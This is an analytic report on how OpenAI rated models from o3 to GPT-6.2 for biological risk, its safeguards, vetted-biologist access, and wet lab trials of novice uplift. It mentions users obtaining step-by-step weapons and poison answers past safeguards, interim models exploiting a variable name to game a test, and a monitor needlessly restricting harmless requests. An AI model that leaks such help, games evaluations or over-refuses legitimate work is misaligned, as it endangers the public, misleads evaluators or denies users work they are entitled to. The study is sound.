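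His point also raises the question of whether o3, which had been available since April, had adequate safeguards. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said companies may have released models like these without them. OpenAI has a partial defence, because it said in June that o3 already had early versions of the same protections. But "early versions" implies that they were incomplete, and if small steps add up, as OpenAI argued in July, o3 was at most one small step from the model that needed the full set. Although the evidence doesn't show that o3 was High, it does show that OpenAI had little basis for being confident that it wasn't.

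Later reporting bears on whether even the full set was adequate. According to Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, OpenAI's systems blocked most requests about biological weapons and poisons, but some ChatGPT users still got step-by-step answers that a person with high-school biology could follow. OpenAI suspended their accounts. If the report is accurate, the outer layers failed in those cases, and enforcement came only after the users had their answers. The report doesn't establish that the answers were correct or that the users couldn't have found them elsewhere.

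The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for taking precautions before it had proof. The praise seems deserved, since the test scores hardly required the precautions. But the precautions also hinder legitimate users. About a third of what the reasoning monitor flagged in the hard cases was harmless, and the biologists who attacked the system reported 25 instances where it was needlessly restrictive.

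Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wrote that the claim that models only repeat what a search would find may have been true in 2024 but no longer was. The results for ChatGPT agent support him more on the effort models save than on the information they provide. SecureBio found that the agent was unusually good at locating facts in obscure publications and combining them, and the seven experts thought it could compress days of research into minutes, but a sufficiently patient searcher could have found the same facts. The only controlled comparison with search engines, the novice trial, found no clear advantage, though its participants faced the refusals that Barak was defending.

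### From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

In August 2025 OpenAI also treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, as High, and repeated the sentence about lacking definitive evidence. In 2026 it treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High.

OpenAI's biology assessment for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, omits the sentence but keeps the precaution. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI concludes that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High" and adds that wet lab studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". Its summary of the same findings is more definite, stating that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology.

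OpenAI now gives a mark for each test, based on expert scores. It reports a second score that counts every refusal as correct, because a model that refuses may still know the answer.

| Test | OpenAI's mark | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Open-ended ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
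| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

TroubleshootingBench is a newer set of 156 questions about errors in unpublished laboratory procedures that experts wrote from their own work. Astra passes three of the four tests, but it passes the tacit-knowledge test only if refusals count as correct. OpenAI thinks that test and TroubleshootingBench may be too easy for current models and is considering retiring both, which would leave one pass and one failure. On ProtocolQA, which was the best evidence for keeping o1 below High in 2024, Astra still scores close to the median scientist. As in 2024, none of the tests measures how much the model helps a novice.

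OpenAI used firmer wording for GPT-6.2, released on 17 November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as having determined that both GPT-6.2 models "meet" the High threshold in biology. This doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI is now convinced, because its summary for GPT-6 Astra used equally firm language, and a few paragraphs later OpenAI called that designation precautionary. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also describes mixed changes in the model's biology scores, with no distinct step up.

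OpenAI has not rated any of these models Critical in biology. GPT-6 Astra is rated Critical for cybersecurity, which OpenAI assesses separately. To test for Critical capability in biology, OpenAI checks whether a model can predict the results of unpublished experiments, on the theory that designing a new pathogen would require similar skill. Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests. It came closest when predicting how well variants of a virus used to carry genes would assemble, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.6, nearly the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

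These marks are provisional. OpenAI says they are difficult to set, and for three of the tests it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also retired an earlier test after some interim versions of the model inferred from a variable name that each problem had a single right answer. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes exploratory tests that OpenAI added for GPT-6.2. In one, the model carries out parts of a simulated laboratory workflow by itself, which is relevant to the second route to Critical.

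### GPT-Rosalind and access for vetted biologists

Safeguards that withhold detailed laboratory help from novices also withhold it from scientists. In June 2025, OpenAI said it was working on fuller access for vetted institutions. In April 2026, it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug development whose customers included Amgen and Moderna. The latest version, GPT-Rosalind-6, came out on 30 October. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no additional training. OpenAI changed only which requests the model answers and who can use it. The company says the model still refuses to help make biological weapons, and classifies it as High in biology.

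GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as Astra, which allows a rare check of how much refusals distort the scores. On a biological knowledge test built with Gryphon Scientific, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and Astra refused 29.2%. They answered 78.3% and 63.3% correctly, respectively. This appears to be the 60-question tacit-knowledge test, since Astra's score is the same. If so, GPT-Rosalind-6 got 47 questions right, one short of OpenAI's 80% mark. Counting refusals as correct raises its score to 85%, below the 90% Astra gets by the same method. Astra would probably have got some of the questions it refused wrong, and the model's real ability on this test is close to the mark, not well above it.

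An organisation seeking access must show a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use and adequate internal controls. Government bodies apply separately, for approved work such as biodefence and preparing for health emergencies. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2025 that such a programme would make safety depend partly on the security of the organisations it admits. Customers must therefore restrict the model to authorised users and have a qualified person review its output before it informs an experiment.

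## What laboratory trials say about help for novices

OpenAI's definition of High concerns what a novice could make with a model's help, but a written test doesn't involve making anything. A novice has to ask the right question, notice when the answer is wrong and then carry out the procedure by hand. When OpenAI (2024) announced a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, it gave the example of mass spectrometry, a way of identifying molecules. Performing this step correctly with real samples is much harder than writing down that an experiment needs it.

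Even on written questions, novices don't get the full benefit of a model's knowledge. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores on a set of difficult virology troubleshooting questions. The latest models scored 55–61% alone, while novices using models, possibly older ones, scored 28%. The novices still beat leading experts, who averaged 22%, but the questions didn't test whether novices could get an experiment to work.

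A wet lab trial can test whether a model helps novices do laboratory work. Like OpenAI's 2024 experiment, it compares people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Participants do harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills to the dangerous ones. Researchers judge them by physical results, such as whether cells are alive, so a fluent written answer doesn't count.

### The Los Alamos pilot

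OpenAI and Los Alamos planned to test GPT-4o, including its voice and vision features, with both experts and novices. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the pilot study that Los Alamos published in December 2025, included only novices. They were ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Five used o1 and the internet, and five used only the internet. The researchers had first tried a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, but volunteers found it distracting, and it often told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

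Participants had two attempts at a three-day task in which they tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Laboratory analysis confirmed the product for three of the five people with o1 and two of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance half the time. On the first attempt, three people with o1 finished and one without it did, a gap that would be matched or exceeded by chance about one time in four. Specialists helped anyone who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference.

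The researchers describe the results as consistent with uplift but too few to be statistically significant. An earlier newsletter item, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), stated more confidently that the findings show ways AI can raise novices' skills, but results from ten people can't support that claim.

In June 2025 OpenAI said it was also investing in wet lab studies of novices doing harmless substitute tasks. It does not appear to have published such a study of its own. It may have meant a trial by the research nonprofit Active Site, which OpenAI staff helped with and which began eight days after the statement.

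### The Active Site trial

The trial is the largest public test of whether language models help novices in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) lists three funders: the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body that OpenAI helped to found), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over the design. Staff from several AI companies, including OpenAI, helped with design and operations. One of the two senior authors was Luca Righetti, who in 2024 had questioned OpenAI's reliance on written tests.

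Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates. Half studied a biological subject, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they came to a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which procedures and materials to use. Scientists assessed their samples without knowing which group each came from.

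The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. At the start, the OpenAI models were o3, o4-mini and older ones, all of which the company had rated below High. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks.

Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence, a stand-in for building a virus from its genetic code. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task.

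| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

### What nine finishers can show

In the last row, four people in the AI group finished, compared with five in the other group. Two more finishers would have put the AI group ahead. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

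Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that difference. At the 6.6% rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%. By the usual formula, an 80% chance would have required about 315 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

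The trial rules out a very large effect. The 95% interval for the AI group's completion rate is about 2% to 13%, far below the 40% in the plan.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the core sequence by coincidence.) They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 85%. The estimate is useful as a best guess, but the interval includes a drop of about a quarter in the chance of success, and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data.

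The best evidence of a benefit comes from the task of growing human cells. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average, and its higher success rate narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the control group (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four tasks separately because, they argue, each measures a distinct skill. That is fair for a claim about cell culture alone, but nobody had singled out that task beforehand, and a corrected threshold of 0.0125 would exclude both results. Leaving out people who dropped out also weakens the protection that random assignment gives against bias.

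The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps come in sequence and anyone who reaches a late one also counts at all the earlier ones. A small early lead can therefore carry through to the end.

### Wrong advice and unpractised hands

The trial may have found little benefit because text can't teach hand skills, or because the models gave bad advice. Better models might give better advice, but their text probably still wouldn't teach hand skills.

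Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI supports the first, arguing in *Tacit Knowledge* that biologists learn by repeated failure beside someone experienced. Olvera notes that students may need more than 50 attempts to transfer liquid properly. Participants' opinions partly fit this, since both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone work, as more helpful than any single model. But with no teacher, 78% of the people without AI passed the liquid-handling test and 55% learned to keep human cells alive. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be harder because it relies on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye.

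Far fewer people managed to assemble DNA. Much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right pieces and materials, which the models often got wrong. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the correct ones. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

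A later study by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the models also found that the models often gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans conclude that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier, and report that 2026 models give more accurate advice on the same work. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to current models. The study doesn't show whether novices would now succeed, because nobody in it used the better advice in a laboratory.

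### The result and the 2025 precaution

OpenAI had been treating models as High for seven months when the trial came out. On one reading, the result undercuts that decision, because novices with weeks of access to leading models did no better on the most important measure than those without AI. The result also surprised people who study the risk. Before it came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of novices would finish without AI and 27% with it. Afterwards, the respondents' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

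Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that if a weapon takes seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, the whole plan has less than a 1% chance, so a model that helps with a few steps still leaves success very unlikely. This is right if the model helps with only a few steps. But if it raised every step from 50% to 70%, about the 1.4-fold gain that Hong and colleagues estimate for a typical task, the chance of finishing would rise from 0.8% to about 8%. A modest gain on each task could therefore greatly raise the chance of completing a whole project, but too few participants finished in the trial to test this.

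A broader argument against the precaution is that the evidence was thin from the start. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the studies available before either laboratory trial. It found that they dealt mostly with access to information, and that nobody had shown how better information would lead to an attack, which also requires materials, equipment, skill and a means of release. It recommended studying that whole chain and focusing on AI built specifically for biology, rather than on all general-purpose models.

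Three of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research arm and one at Mistral AI. Both companies sell general-purpose models and could benefit if regulators focused elsewhere. The other nine came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The group identified a real gap, but also concluded that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase risk. They based this partly on OpenAI's January 2024 experiment, which was too small to show that.

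On the other reading, the trial is weak evidence about later models or about people who have learned to use them well. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. Participants had four hours of training with AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. More practice might have helped, although the people who used AI most were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, perhaps because people who were struggling asked more questions. The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker, who would have to find a laboratory and materials and combine the separate tasks into one project.

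The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI was wrong to act. The company decided before the results existed, on the grounds that it couldn't rule out meaningful help, and the trial can't rule out a doubling. OpenAI has never said how large a gain would be meaningful, so even a precise estimate of 1.4 would not settle whether a model is High.

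Writing for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, Righetti (2026) says the result suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from written tests, but that trials may understate what models can do in real use. He also says such evidence comes late because the study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. He wants trials about twice a year, with safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed. This would work only for models whose safeguards a company can still tighten after release.

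No wet lab trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. The forecasters expected about 7% of the AI group to finish if Active Site repeated its trial in 2026.

### Faster work by scientists

OpenAI has published its own laboratory work, but with scientists rather than novices. In *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes to a common method for copying DNA, scientists at the start-up Red Queen Bio tried them, and the model used the results to suggest further changes. The final version produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original from the same amount of starting DNA. Most of the gain came from one simple change in how the scientists handled the bacterial cells.

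This shows that a model can improve a real procedure when skilled people carry out its suggestions. It doesn't measure uplift, because OpenAI had no comparison group of scientists trying to improve the method without GPT-5. OpenAI also cautions that the gains are specific to its set-up. The result has little bearing on the High threshold, since the scientists already had the skills a novice lacks. Help for experts matters more for the Critical threshold, which covers dangerous new threats. Righetti expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run.

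Robots could eventually make the two kinds of help harder to separate. Red Queen Bio and another company built a robot that turns plain-language instructions into laboratory work. It reproduced most of the relative improvement from an early version of the new method, but produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as human scientists did. Scientific American describes a larger project in which GPT-5 designed protein-production experiments and sent them to robotic systems at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports more than 36,000 experiments and a result 40% better than the previous best. A novice with access to such a system would need less laboratory skill, but neither project tested novices.
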